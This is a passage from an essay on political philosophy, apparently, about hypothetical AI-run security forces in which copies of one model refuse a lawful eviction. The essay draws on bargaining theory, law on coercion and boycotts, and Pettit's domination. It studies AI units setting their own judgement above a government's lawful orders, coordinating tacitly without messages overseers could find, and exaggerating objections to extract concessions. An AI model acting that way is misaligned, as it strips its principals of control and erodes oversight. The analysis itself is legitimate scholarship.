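If a copy knows that the others will probably decide as it does, it has a reason to be more reluctant to refuse a lawful order. One nurse may take Friday off, but that does not mean every nurse on the ward may do so. Likewise, a country can excuse individual soldiers from evictions because others will replace them. A copy should therefore consider whether it would be acceptable for the whole force to refuse. It should also give more weight to the possibility that it is wrong, since the other copies would probably make the same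 mistake.

The same knowledge strengthens the case for refusing to fire. A lone soldier may wonder whether refusing will save anyone, since the next soldier might shoot. A copy that expects every other copy to refuse can expect the protesters to survive if it refuses.

A unit can still know that the eviction will fail without refusing in order to make it fail. To find out whether the units refuse for that purpose, an investigator could adapt the simulated eviction described earlier and tell a copy that all the others will obey. If the copy still refuses, its refusal does not depend on the collective effect. If it refuses only when the others do, it has joined a collective act, or at least followed the others. Vaid found both patterns in cheating, depending on the model.

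Mutual awareness does not amount to agreement in competition law either. Firms may raise prices partly because they expect their rivals to follow, without having agreed to anything. But copies may be able to predict one another far better than rival firms can. Each might work out that if it demanded an inquiry into the protesters' complaints, all the others would too. They could then make a collective demand of the government without exchanging any messages for an investigator to find. This seems closer to acting in concert than the case of the soldiers in separate rooms, because each copy would be relying on the others to make its own demand effective.

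Article 94 also punishes service members who know of a mutiny and fail to take all reasonable means to tell their superiors. Even if the units' refusal is not mutiny, the reason for that rule applies to them. A copy that knows how the others will respond and says nothing hides the loss of the whole force, whereas a soldier who quietly intends to refuse hides the loss of only one person.

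## How can a refusal give bargaining power if nobody bargains?

A ministry that knows its whole force would refuse to clear the camp will probably never give the order. The eviction then doesn't happen, and the government has changed its policy because of the machines, even though they have neither refused an order nor asked for a change.

### Refusals that never happen

Suppose the minister asks officials to plan the eviction. They run the order through a simulator and find that the model refuses about half the time. The minister can order an eviction that may end with 1,000 machines standing idle in front of the cameras, or choose a milder policy that no unit would refuse, such as fencing off the camp and diverting traffic around it. The minister chooses the fence. When another camp appears a year later, the officials remember the test and don't propose an eviction at all. After a few years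 the force has a perfect record of obedience, because nobody gives it an order it might refuse.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions and discussed it in a chapter on influence in *Man and His Government*. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates the rule with a president who sends Congress only those bills that most members are likely to accept. Congress passes them all, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Likewise, a force's perfect record of obedience would be poor evidence that the government controls it, because the government may have given only the orders it expected the force to accept.

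Nor would it show that the force has power over the government in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. For them, people are subject to power only if they give way for fear of a threatened sanction and know what the other side expects. Without a threatened sanction, there is at most influence, and units that have only produced some test results have threatened nobody. Whether their influence could still count as coercion is a separate question.

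Likewise, a leader who knows that the units will refuse an order to fire has less reason to plan a massacre, and most people would welcome that effect. But nobody can count the massacres that leaders decided not to order, so this benefit is as hard to observe as the lost eviction.

Researchers who study money in politics have a similar problem, because politicians may adjust to the wishes of the rich before anyone lobbies them. *The Wealth-Power Nexus* (Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen) describes how Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page avoided it by comparing preferences with outcomes. They used 1,779 cases in which pollsters had asked Americans about a policy question before Congress. A change happened about 18% of the time when fewer than one in five wealthy citizens supported it, and 45% of the time when four in five did. An investigator could likewise compare the orders a government gave before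 and after it automated its force. A sharp fall in eviction orders would suggest that officials were anticipating refusals, although a change in public opinion might also explain it.

### When the government gives up

Suppose the eviction is worth 100 points to the government if the force carries it out fully, and the fence is worth 60. One model runs a share s of the force. With probability q all of its units refuse, and otherwise they all obey. Human officers who always obey make up the rest. If results fall in proportion to the number of missing units, a refusal leaves the government with 100(1 − s) points. On average, ordering the eviction is therefore worth

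100(1 − q) + 100(1 − s)q = 100(1 − sq)

The government does better with the fence once this figure falls below 60, which happens when sq exceeds 0.4. If the model runs the whole force (s = 1), the government gives up the eviction when the chance of refusal is above 40%, and if the model runs half the force (s = 0.5), when it is above 80%. If the model runs 40% of the force or less, the government has no reason to give up the eviction, because even a certain refusal leaves it with at least 60 points.

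Results will not always fall in proportion to the share of the force that refuses. Clearing a square may take nearly every unit, since protesters can walk back in through any gap in the line. In that case the eviction fails whether half the force refuses or all of it does, and the threshold returns to 40%. For a smaller camp, half the force might be enough. The table gives the chance of refusal above which the government gives up. Its last column assumes that the government has bought two models that are equally likely to refuse but decide independently.

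| What the task needs | One model runs every unit | One model runs half, human officers the rest | Two models run half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in proportion to the units that act | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Nearly every unit | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| Any half of the units | 40% | Never gives up | 63% |

Adding a second supplier's model can make a ministry's problem worse. If a task needs nearly every unit, a refusal by either model is enough to stop the operation. If results are proportional to the number of units that obey, a second model makes them less variable, as the formula for correlated refusals implies, but does not change the average. Human reserves help more, if they would actually obey.

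These figures also assume that a failed eviction is worth nothing. If the ministry could put up the fence after a refusal and be no worse off, it would always try the eviction first, so it gives up the eviction in advance only because failure would leave it worse off. Suppose a public refusal encourages more protesters to come, so that the fence is then worth only 30 points. With the whole force on one model, the ministry would give up the eviction when the chance of refusal was above 57%.

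A model that is more likely to refuse may therefore produce fewer refusals. Suppose a government considers ten evictions a year and runs its whole force on one model, and a failed eviction is again worth nothing to it. If the model refuses 30% of the time, the government orders all ten evictions and gets about three refusals. If the model refuses 50% of the time, the government orders none and gets no refusals, so counting refusals would make this model look more obedient than the first.

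All these decisions depend on how likely officials think a refusal is, and they may be wrong. Bachrach and Baratz suggest a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where people give way to what they think someone else wants, then discover that they misread that person. If the true chance of refusal is 10% but officials believe it is 50%, the government settles for 60 points when ordering the eviction would have brought an average of 90. It may never discover the mistake, because it never gives the order. More simulator tests would help if copies behave in them as they would in the square. A minister who privately dislikes evictions could also use the risk of refusal as an excuse not to order one, and there would be no refused order on record to check that claim against.

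### A refuser with a price

In the example so far, the government loses something but the units gain nothing. Bargaining power normally means being able to get something in return. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate how much.

A bargaining problem between two parties consists of the agreements they could reach and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach none. *Bargaining problems* calls such a problem nontrivial if some agreement is better for both parties than the disagreement point. Nash did not model the offers and counteroffers. He listed properties that a reasonable division should have, including that the parties leave no shared gain unclaimed, and proved that only one rule has them all. As *Nash bargaining solution* explains, the rule selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

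(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

Suppose the model runs the whole force and is certain to refuse the eviction unless it gets a concession. Without a deal, the government puts up the fence and gets 60 points, and the units get 0. The units' points describe only which deals they would accept.

If the units would not evict the protesters whatever the government offered, no possible agreement includes the eviction. The government can then get at most 60 points, so the two sides have no gain to divide. The refusal leaves the government 40 points worse off but wins the units no concession.

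Now suppose that the units would lift their refusal for a price. Let c be the cost of the concession to the government, and assume that it is worth the same amount to the units. Let k be the smallest concession that would overcome their objection. With a deal, the government gets 100 − c, so it gains 40 − c over the fence, and the units gain c − k. The two gains always add up to 40 − k, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

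c = (40 + k)/2

| Smallest concession the units would accept (k) | Concession they get (c) | What the government is left with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 30 | 35 | 65 |
| More than 40 | None | 60 |

The more strongly a unit objects to an order, the larger the concession it gets, until no deal can benefit both sides and it gets nothing. Units that would obey in return for a concession therefore have a reason to exaggerate their objection, but not so much that the government stops making offers.

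A refusal takes an option away from the government even if nothing can change the refuser's mind. But only a refuser that can lift its refusal has bargaining power, because it can demand something in return for restoring the option. Bargaining power is therefore a poor measure of the damage a refusal does. In this example, the government loses 40 points when the units are immovable, and 20 when they have no objection of their own (k = 0) and would obey in return for something.

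AI-run units may win a concession without asking for it. If officials have learned from tests that the model running the units will carry out an eviction only after an inquiry into the protesters' complaints, they may hold the inquiry before anyone requests one. The record would then show an inquiry, followed by units obeying the eviction order. This can happen only if some concession would end the refusal and officials can discover what it is.

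Human reserves reduce both kinds of power. If officers could achieve 80 points' worth of the eviction without the machines, the government would lose only 20 points from an immovable refusal. With k = 0, units willing to deal would get a concession of 10 instead of 20.

Nash's model leaves out how the parties got into their positions. As Kibris notes in a survey of bargaining theory, two negotiations with the same possible agreements and the same disagreement point count as one problem with one solution, however different they are in practice. Suppose the units also abandon the border until they get a deal, which costs the government another 50 points. Its disagreement payoff falls from 60 to 10, and the concession rises from 20 to 45. The formula would give the same result if a flood had left the border open all along. A minister can use it to estimate how much the units are likely to get,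 but not to judge whether they are entitled to it.

### Investors who leave without asking for anything

Political scientists have debated a similar kind of power for decades. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Charles Lindblom asked why governments don't double the minimum wage or impose the strictest possible environmental rules. According to Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), Lindblom's answer was that many reforms automatically trigger punishments such as unemployment and a sluggish economy. Governments cannot order people to invest or hire, so they have to offer inducements. Politicians foresee the damage and don't pursue the reforms.

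This can happen without investors demanding anything. Each can move money out of the country because profits will be lower there, without consulting the others or caring about the government's plans. Bennett and colleagues call such effects emergent influences, since economic forces change policy without anyone directly intending it. Aytac (2022), in *Global political legitimacy and the structural power of capital*, says a group has structural power when institutions make going against its preferences so damaging that others conform, whether or not the group tries to bring this about. Aytac cites studies suggesting that competition for investment has led governments to cut corporate taxes and loosen labour standards, and describes the result as "a form of ruling without intention to rule".

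That phrase would also suit a force whose refusals the government merely foresees. Critics object that it stretches the idea of power too far. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out the political scientist Keith Dowding's view in order to reject it. Dowding thinks capitalists are often "systematically lucky", meaning that society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. To find out whether they are also powerful, he would ask if they could respond when someone challenged their interests.

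By this standard, the protesters are lucky if they keep their camp because the model's values happen to match theirs. A developer that dislikes evictions might be lucky too. Suppose the government tries to retrain the model to carry them out. The developer has power if it can block the retraining by withholding the model's parameters, but not if it can only complain.

Lukes and Haglund reply that luck cannot explain why outcomes match a group's interests year after year. Capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, and a comparison with Scandinavia shows that countries differ in how much power they allow capitalists to have. A government that runs its whole force on one model has also made a choice, and makes it again each time it renews the contract.

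In *Capitalists rule ok*, the philosopher Brian Barry (2002) defends a broader use of the word "power". He argues that anyone who thinks voters have power over politicians, or consumers over producers, must also accept that owners of capital have power over governments, because in each case one side adjusts to what the other would do. Replying to Dowding in *Capitalists Rule. OK*, Barry (2003) adds that only arbitrary limits on the concept could exclude the collective power of capitalists. Barry's argument seems right, but it makes this sort of power very common. A politician who drops an unpopular tax because of the next election is also anticipating a reaction, and few people would call that a defect of democracy. Someone who objects to an AI-run force having this sort of power has to explain why voters should have it and the force should not.

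The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers an explanation for capital that might also apply here. In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, Christiano (2010) argues that firms must cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly even at some cost to their profits, and that obeying the law is not always enough. He thinks the willingness to use greater power breaches democratic norms, but merely having it does not. On this view, a developer that sells a model that refuses to carry out evictions might still fail in its duty to a democratic government, even if the sale is lawful. Christiano accepts that the duty to cooperate has limits, and an order to shoot peaceful protesters would surely fall outside them.

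Other critics doubt that governments are as trapped as Lindblom suggested. Przeworski and Wallerstein tested the idea with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is false in a static sense, because with suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. Culpepper points out in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that earlier theories had trouble explaining why business so often loses political battles.

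*The capital flight quadrilemma* (Bennett, 2021) lists four ways governments can respond to capital flight: adapt their policies to suit investors, accept that some capital will leave, agree on common taxes and rules with other countries, or restrict the movement of capital. Each means giving up something of value. A government facing a mass refusal could similarly drop the order, give it anyway and accept gaps in enforcement, or pay for a reserve of human officers. Common rules with other countries would do little to help, because investors leave to earn more elsewhere, whereas the units object to the eviction itself, whatever neighbouring countries allow.

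### Where the comparison fails

The main difference is that a concession can usually win investors back. A government that raises the minimum wage can regain some of them with a tax cut, and it can find out how large the cut must be by watching what they do. Investors are therefore like the units that would lift their refusal for a concession, even if no investor ever speaks to a minister. Units that refuse unconditionally can block one policy, but they cannot get anything in exchange for allowing it, so in this respect they have less power than investors.

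Refusals by AI-run forces may affect fewer policies than investors' decisions do. Almost any measure that lowers profits can drive investors away, while a model trained not to evict peaceful protesters has no effect on the budget. The difference depends on how wide a range of orders the model refuses. If it refused every order it judged unfair, officials would have to consider its reaction to most of what they wanted the force to do.

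Within the area it affects, a mass refusal is harder for a government to absorb than a withdrawal of investment. Investors have different costs and expectations, so a moderate reform drives only some of them away, and the government can watch the figures and adjust. Copies of one model, however, are likely to start refusing together. Investors also generally have no duty to invest, whereas someone may have a duty to the government to carry out the eviction.

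No one decides what the world's investors will object to, but a developer can choose which reactions from its AI the government has to anticipate, because it can retrain every unit at once. The government has some power in return. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* describes states and large firms as depending on each other, because firms need access to markets that states regulate. A developer that wants military contracts also has to anticipate the government's reactions, and may remove a refusal from its model before any official complains.

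## Can there be coercion when nobody demands anything?

A ministry that drops an eviction because it expects its forces to refuse has changed its policy without receiving a demand. Nozick and Wertheimer would deny that it was coerced, because both analyse coercion as a conditional threat. If they are right, silent and announced refusals can never be coercive, however much they harm the government. But some philosophers, judges and international lawyers recognise forms of coercion in which nobody demands anything.

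### Does coercion need a demand?

One reason to require a demand is that coercers usually get what they want through the victim's own choice. A robber who says "your money or your life" gets the wallet because the victim decides to hand it over, whereas a pickpocket takes it without the victim deciding anything, which we call theft rather than coercion. A government that faces a silent refusal has no demand to comply with. When it decides to fence off the camp, it is responding to a fact about its forces, much as it might postpone a parade because of rain.

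Requiring a demand also keeps the definition of coercion from becoming too broad. People frustrate one another's plans all the time, for instance by taking the last seat on a train or resigning in a busy week, but this is rarely coercion.

An older idea of coercion did not require a demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, linked coercion with violence, by which he meant whatever goes against a thing's inclination. A guard who drags a prisoner into a cell coerces the prisoner in this sense, even without demanding anything.

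Even where coercion works through the victim's choices, the coercer may not have to say what they want. Anderson, in *Coercion in Employment*, considers a boss who regularly dismisses workers for displeasing them. The workers can infer the threat, and may work out how to please the boss without being told. Anderson treats coercion as the use of superior power, which the boss must use intentionally and at will. A boss could not coerce a programmer with several good job offers in this way, because losing the job would barely disrupt her life. Anderson also excludes demands that employers have to make to stay in business, such as telling staff to turn up for work, but does not exclude telling one of them to have sex with the boss.

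An AI-run force could behave like Anderson's boss. Suppose its units have never asked for anything, but after the minister criticises the model's developer, they take 30 minutes instead of 10 to answer emergency calls. When the minister apologises, they go back to 10. Officials would soon learn to avoid such criticism. If the units were slowing down on purpose, this would be coercion on Anderson's account, even without a demand.

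A silent refusal to evict is different because the minister cannot end it by pleasing the units. They answer emergency calls in 10 minutes and decline to evict protesters, whatever the minister says about the developer. If training has already settled how they respond to evictions, they are not using their power at will either. When the units announce their refusal, the ministry can see this more easily because they explain what they object to. On Anderson's account, neither refusal is coercion unless someone chose the units' disposition to refuse in order to use the power that comes with it.

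### The dockworkers who refused Soviet cargo

American dockworkers once tried to defend a mass refusal by arguing that they only wanted to avoid taking part. On 9 January 1980, shortly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, union president Thomas Gleason ordered members to stop handling cargo going to or coming from the Soviet Union. The dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *International Longshoremen's Association, AFL-CIO, et al. v. Allied International, Inc* (1982). The order covered ports from Maine to Texas and Puerto Rico and included grain and other food, although members would finish any Russian ship they had already started on. The union's leaders said the order responded to overwhelming demands from members, who did not want to work Russian ships while the Soviet Union behaved as it did.

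Much of the loss fell on Allied International, an American company that imported Russian wood and resold it in the United States. An American shipping line carried the wood from Leningrad and employed a Boston firm, Clark, to unload it. Clark hired its dockworkers through the union, under an agreement in which the union had promised not to strike. The boycott stopped Allied's shipments completely. Allied had to renegotiate its Russian contracts and buy much less wood, which put its ability to supply its customers at risk. Its managers tried to persuade the union to let them fulfil the contracts. When union officials said the boycott would continue, Allied sued for damages.

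Congress had made it illegal for a union to get workers to refuse to handle goods if "an object" of the refusal was to force one business to stop dealing with another. Such pressure on businesses outside a dispute is called a secondary boycott. The union argued that it had no quarrel with Allied, the shipping line or Clark, and only wanted to free its members from the morally repugnant duty of handling Soviet goods. A trial judge had dismissed Allied's claim, describing the action as a boycott of Russian goods with incidental effects on the companies that traded in them. A defender of the units could likewise say that they want nothing from the government except to be left out of the eviction.

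The justices unanimously rejected this defence. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that many secondary boycotts are meant to spare workers from handling goods they object to. If a union can reasonably expect such a boycott to threaten neutral businesses with ruin or substantial loss, he reasoned, courts must treat pressure on those businesses as at least one of the boycott's aims, because otherwise the ban on secondary boycotts would be meaningless. The union was responsible for the foreseeable consequences of its conduct, and it had known what the boycott was costing Allied.

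The Court also declined to exempt political boycotts. It agreed with the appeals court that a union's use of its powers against neutral businesses was worse when the purpose was political and far removed from ordinary union work. The right to free speech did not protect the boycott either. The union and its members could oppose Soviet policy in many ways that did not infringe the rights of others.

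Under this reasoning, both the silent and the announced refusal in the square would be open to objection. Anyone can foresee that the camp will stay if 1,000 units stand still, so stopping the eviction would count as one of the units' objects. But preventing a massacre would also count as an object of refusing to fire. We therefore can't use a rule that treats foreseeable effects as aims to decide which refusal is objectionable, the refusal to evict or the refusal to fire.

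The Court had a narrower reason for inferring the dockworkers' object from the effects of their refusal. Congress wanted to protect businesses caught up in other people's disputes, and unions could otherwise have escaped the ban by describing their motives carefully. The Court did not find that the dockworkers secretly wanted to hurt Allied. The same law preserves a union's right to pressure an employer with whom it has a dispute. The government issued the eviction order, so it is a party to the dispute rather than a bystander. The closest equivalent to Allied would be a shopkeeper whose street the camp blocks or, if the units abandoned the border, a border town with no part in the argument over the decree.

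The union's members followed an order from Gleason, whereas isolated copies of a model have no leader to tell them to refuse. The union also differed in that it drew part of its power from federal labour law and had promised not to strike. The case reached the justices before any trial, so they decided only that Allied had alleged a violation.

Other rulings on the same boycott also depended on the particular statute, not on a general theory of when a refusal is coercive. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the ban on secondary boycotts, ordered the Boston dockworkers to unload Allied's wood. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association et al*, as reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, another branch of the union had refused to load superphosphoric acid onto three ships bound for the Soviet Union. The Court held that the Norris-LaGuardia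 Act, which restricts federal judges' power to stop strikes, covers politically motivated stoppages. The employer therefore could not get an injunction while an arbitrator considered whether the refusal had broken the contract.

### A boycott with a long list of demands

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) about ten weeks after the Allied decision. In 1966, several hundred black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had launched a boycott of white merchants at a meeting of the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. They had given civic and business leaders a long list of demands for equality and racial justice, including desegregated schools and the hiring of black police officers. The campaign consisted mostly of speeches and nonviolent picketing, but it also involved some violence and threats of violence. The merchants sued in 1969,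 and the Mississippi courts awarded them more than $1 million.

Justice Stevens opened the Court's opinion by noting that "concerted action" can mean an unlawful conspiracy or a constitutionally protected assembly. The Court held that the Constitution protected the nonviolent boycott, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case compares to traditional forms of expression. Mississippi could make people pay for losses caused by violence or threats of violence, but not for losses caused by customers peacefully deciding to shop elsewhere.

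The dockworkers asked Allied for nothing and lost, while the boycotters presented a long list of demands and largely won. We would expect the opposite if a demand were what made a refusal coercive. Part of the explanation is that shoppers were free to withhold their business, while the dockworkers' union had agreed not to stop work. The Court also accepted that Congress could restrict union pressure on neutral businesses as part of a wider balance in labour law, and it gave special weight to the boycotters' purpose of securing equal rights.

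The two decisions are still hard to reconcile. Only public officials could grant some of the boycotters' demands, so the merchants, like Allied, lost money partly because of other people's decisions. Even so, the comparison helps with the square. Units that refuse the lawful eviction are like the dockworkers if someone promised the government that the units would do the work. Units that refuse to fire are more like the shoppers, because the government has no claim to what they are withholding.

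### Taking a choice away from a state

International law also has to distinguish coercion from ordinary pressure. States may not intervene in matters another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or alliances. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define coercion.

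We can understand this kind of coercion in two ways. The familiar one is extortion, which combines a demand with a threat. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and its allies banned flights to Qatar and disrupted its trade while pressing it to accept thirteen demands, including the closure of the Al Jazeera television station. Qatar held out, but it would be odd to say that it had not faced coercion, since that would reward states for failed attempts.

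Coercion as control requires no demand. One state takes a choice away from another, for instance by hacking an election and changing the vote count. The hack works best if the victim never finds out. Police do something similar to individuals when they freeze a bank account or block a website.

| | Coercion as extortion | Coercion as control | Announced refusal to evict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the government's choice | Someone makes one option more costly | Someone makes one option impossible | One option becomes impossible, unless others can carry it out |
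| Is there a demand? | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Does the government know? | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Does anyone intend to change what the government does? | Yes | Usually, but states have not settled whether this is necessary | Not if the units only want to take no part |

Several governments use language that fits the control model. Australia describes coercive means as those that deprive a state of the ability to control or decide matters that are inherently its own. The United Kingdom's attorney general has suggested that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even when nobody can identify specific conduct that they forced or prevented.

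Both the silent and the announced refusal seem to fit this model, because the government has chosen an eviction and cannot carry it out. But whether they count as coercion may depend on intent. New Zealand and Germany hold that the interfering state must intend to interfere. Without that requirement, a country whose factories polluted its neighbour would be coercing the neighbour whenever the pollution forced it to take protective measures. Units that only want to avoid evicting people are like the polluter, because they change the government's policy only as a side effect.

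In a harder example, one state plants malware in another's military computers, and the malware spreads to the election commission and disrupts a vote. Lawyers who do not think coercion requires a specific intention could call that coercion, and the refusal to evict as well.

Even deliberately affecting another state's policy may not be coercive if it is done by withholding something. The United States has restricted exports of advanced microchips to China to hold back China's chip industry. It is unclear whether the United States is taking a choice away from China or only declining to help with one.

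The ICJ faced a similar question in *Nicaragua*. The United States had armed, trained and funded the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It had also stopped economic aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers accepted that some of the economic measures were lawful in themselves, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. This argument resembles the paradox of blackmail, in which permitted acts become wrong in combination. The judges did not regard the measures as a breach of the rule against intervention, and gave no reasons. They did find that supporting the contras was intervention, and did not require proof that the United States itself aimed to overthrow the government.

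The ICJ also found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo, together with American attacks on Nicaraguan territory, had breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. So ending trade could still be wrongful if it broke an earlier promise, and so could refusing to evict if the supplier had promised otherwise.

The two orders also differ under the non-intervention rule, which protects only choices that international law leaves to the state. Governments have no right under human rights law to shoot peaceful protesters, so a refusal to fire would not interfere with a protected choice, even if it took control of the operation away from the government. But how to police a protest camp is generally the state's decision, within the limits of human rights law.

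All of this applies to the square only by analogy, because the non-intervention rule binds states and protects them from one another. It helps independent countries with different political systems live side by side. No state has authority over another or a general duty to help it, whereas a government has authority over its own forces and normally has a claim to their service. The rule could apply directly if another state were responsible for the refusal, for instance if it had secretly arranged for a supplier to train the model not to defend a disputed border.

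Lawyers also disagree about whether coercion is the right test for unlawful intervention. The Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* includes an argument that the test is becoming outdated for cyber operations, because states can spread disinformation or disrupt infrastructure without meeting it. But lawyers use the test to separate unlawful intervention from lawful interference, and without it or a replacement, a refusal to sell microchips could look as unlawful as hacking an election.

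### Coercion without a coercer

In markets, people can face severe pressure that no particular person puts on them. Robert Hale, an American economist and lawyer, argued in the 1920s that property is itself coercive, because the state enforces an owner's right to withhold things that other people need. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, responds to Hale. Progressive legal scholars and some conservative critics of liberalism use Hale's argument against capitalism today. But the state also enforces people's rights over their own bodies, so by his reasoning those rights would be coercive too.

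Hale's argument would have a similar result in the square. The law protects a soldier who refuses a manifestly unlawful order, so the soldier has a legally enforced right to withhold something the government wants. If that were enough for coercion, every soldier who refused to shoot protesters would be coercing the government. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a different explanation of what can be wrong with withholding a service.

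The philosopher Waheed Hussain had a different concern about markets. According to Franklin-Hall's *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (2025), Hussain accepted that markets coordinate production efficiently but thought they were potentially "authoritarian" because they draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their judgement. When rents rise, for example, thousands of families may leave a city even though nobody has tried to convince them to go.

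A silent refusal could affect officials in a similar way. They might switch to fences because they expect evictions to fail, without being convinced that evictions are wrong. An announced refusal bypasses less of their judgement, because the units give reasons that officials can answer in public or put before a court. This is a reason to announce a refusal, even though the camp stays in the square either way.

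Millum and Garnett argue in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* that an offer of payment can sometimes be coercive even though it contains no threat. They use Garnett's idea of coercion as subjection to another's will, which Garnett distinguishes from being prevented from acting. For example, a flood that prevents the government from clearing the square does not subject it to anyone's will.

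How closely the mass refusal resembles the flood depends on where the disposition to refuse came from and who controls it. If it was an accident of training that nobody knows how to remove, the government has a defective force and a serious practical problem. If the developer chose the disposition and could remove it next week, the government's policy on protest camps depends partly on what the developer wants.

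### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an explanation of what is wrong with this kind of dependence. In "Freedom as Antipower" (1996) and the book *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will and with impunity. He calls this domination. A kind master may never give a slave an unwelcome order, or intend to, but could do so at any time, so the slave has to stay in the master's favour.

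Domination in Pettit's sense therefore requires an agent who could choose to interfere, but that agent need not demand anything or intend to interfere. A drought cannot dominate a farmer, although it may leave the farmer at the mercy of whoever owns the well.

On this account, the main problem is unchecked power over the government, rather than the refusal itself. Suppose the developer can load a new version of the model onto all 1,000 units overnight, and nobody can stop it. Even if the force has obeyed every order for ten years, the government still depends on the developer's goodwill. Another force might refuse orders more often, but if it does so under a rule that the legislature wrote and can amend, nobody gains unchecked power over the government.

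Pettit's theory is about the freedom of people, and it is not obvious that a government can be unfree in a way that matters. But citizens make many of their decisions through an elected government. If a company can veto that government's lawful decisions, citizens are subject to a power they did not grant and cannot easily remove.

Constitutional courts can block policies that voters support without dominating the government, because judges hold office under the law and must publish their reasons, and citizens can amend the constitution. A force that can veto policy dominates an elected government to the extent that the force is not subject to similar checks. One useful check would be a reserve of human officers. Anderson borrows Pettit's term "antipower" for protections such as universal health care and guaranteed work, which let people live decently even if they lose a job. A human reserve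 would similarly let a government keep governing if the machines stopped cooperating.

Domination depends on what armed units or their controllers could do, and armed units can do much more than refuse orders. So even if a veto alone cannot make the government adopt a policy, the units or their controllers could still dominate the government. Every army has the weapons to overthrow its government, but the leaders of a coup by human soldiers have to win over many people, any of whom might refuse or report them. A developer that controlled every copy of a model might not have to persuade anyone.

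The same reasoning applies to a government whose force never refuses. Elections and courts still limit what the government may do, but if a president ignores a court ruling, it has little effect unless someone declines to carry out the president's orders. A president cannot be sure that human soldiers will all obey, but can be sure of a force that never refuses. On Pettit's account, a president with such a force may dominate citizens without ever ordering it to fire, just as the kind master dominates the slave.

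Two other political philosophers, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that Pettit gives too much weight to mere possibilities. In their view, how free people are depends on how likely others are to interfere. If the chance of a president ordering a massacre is one in a million, an obedient force hardly reduces anyone's freedom. Pettit replies that a low probability is little comfort if it depends on the powerful person's continued good mood. For armed forces, the two views are closer than they seem, because a leader who knows that no unit will refuse may become more willing to give the order.

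Building refusals into a force can therefore protect citizens from their government, but it can also give someone else power over that government. A fixed refusal to fire on peaceful protesters protects citizens a great deal and gives outsiders very little power, because it removes a power that no government should have. A refusal to carry out lawful evictions gives whoever controls the model a say over ordinary policy. If the developer can secretly change what the units refuse, even the protection against a massacre lasts only as long as the developer wants it to.

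## What have mass refusals by human soldiers done to governments?

No government has yet faced a refusal by a force that runs on one AI model, but several have faced large groups of human soldiers who refused to act for them. Politicians called some of these refusals mutiny or a threat to democracy, and the soldiers usually offered a defense. In the three cases below, one government gave written assurances and then disowned them, another fled its capital, and a third passed its law despite the refusal.

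### Finer's scale

The political scientist Samuel Finer (1962), in *The Man on Horseback*, studied how armies interfere in politics. He defined intervention as the armed forces' "constrained substitution" of their own policies or people for those of the civilian authorities, and he included refusals to act. He ranked interventions by how far they go:

1. Influence: the military tries to persuade the government by argument or appeals to emotion.
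2. Pressure, or blackmail: it threatens some sanction if the government does not agree.
3. Displacement: it replaces one civilian cabinet with another by violence or the threat of it.
4. Supplantment: it sweeps away civilian rule and governs in its place.

Finer thought generals had a right and a duty to argue their case, as civil servants do. They go beyond influence when they add a sanction, because they are then imposing a policy instead of arguing for it. He admitted that the line was hard to draw for milder sanctions. For example, Field Marshal Montgomery claimed that he and the other military members of Britain's Army Council had agreed to resign together if the cabinet set national service at less than 18 months. The minister concerned denied it, but Finer thought such a threat would have been borderline constitutional. But he considered threats of disobedience unconstitutional in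 all circumstances, so advice that comes with one is blackmail.

Finer uses "blackmail" more broadly than it is used in the paradox of blackmail, which concerns threats to do something permissible. He also did not separate threats from warnings, so he would probably have counted a general's announcement that the troops would not clear the square as blackmail, even if the general asked for nothing.

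The scale measures how far an army goes, which is little help in judging whether it was right. In April 1960, South Korean police fired on crowds protesting against a rigged election, and 115 people died. General Song Yo Chan told President Syngman Rhee that the army would probably refuse to shoot if the students rioted again. Days later, army tanks passed a protest in Seoul without intervening, huge crowds came out, and Rhee resigned. Finer lists this among the ways an army can bring down a government, but it closely resembles the refusal to fire that most people would want from soldiers.

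### The Curragh, March 1914

In 1914 the British government was about to give Ireland its own parliament under the Home Rule Bill. Unionists in Ulster, in the north, had raised a force of about 100,000 volunteers to resist it. The government decided to send troops to guard arms depots there, and on 20 March General Sir Arthur Paget, who commanded the army in Ireland, told his senior officers that operations in Ulster might follow. He said officers who lived in Ulster could stay away, but any others who refused to serve would be dismissed.

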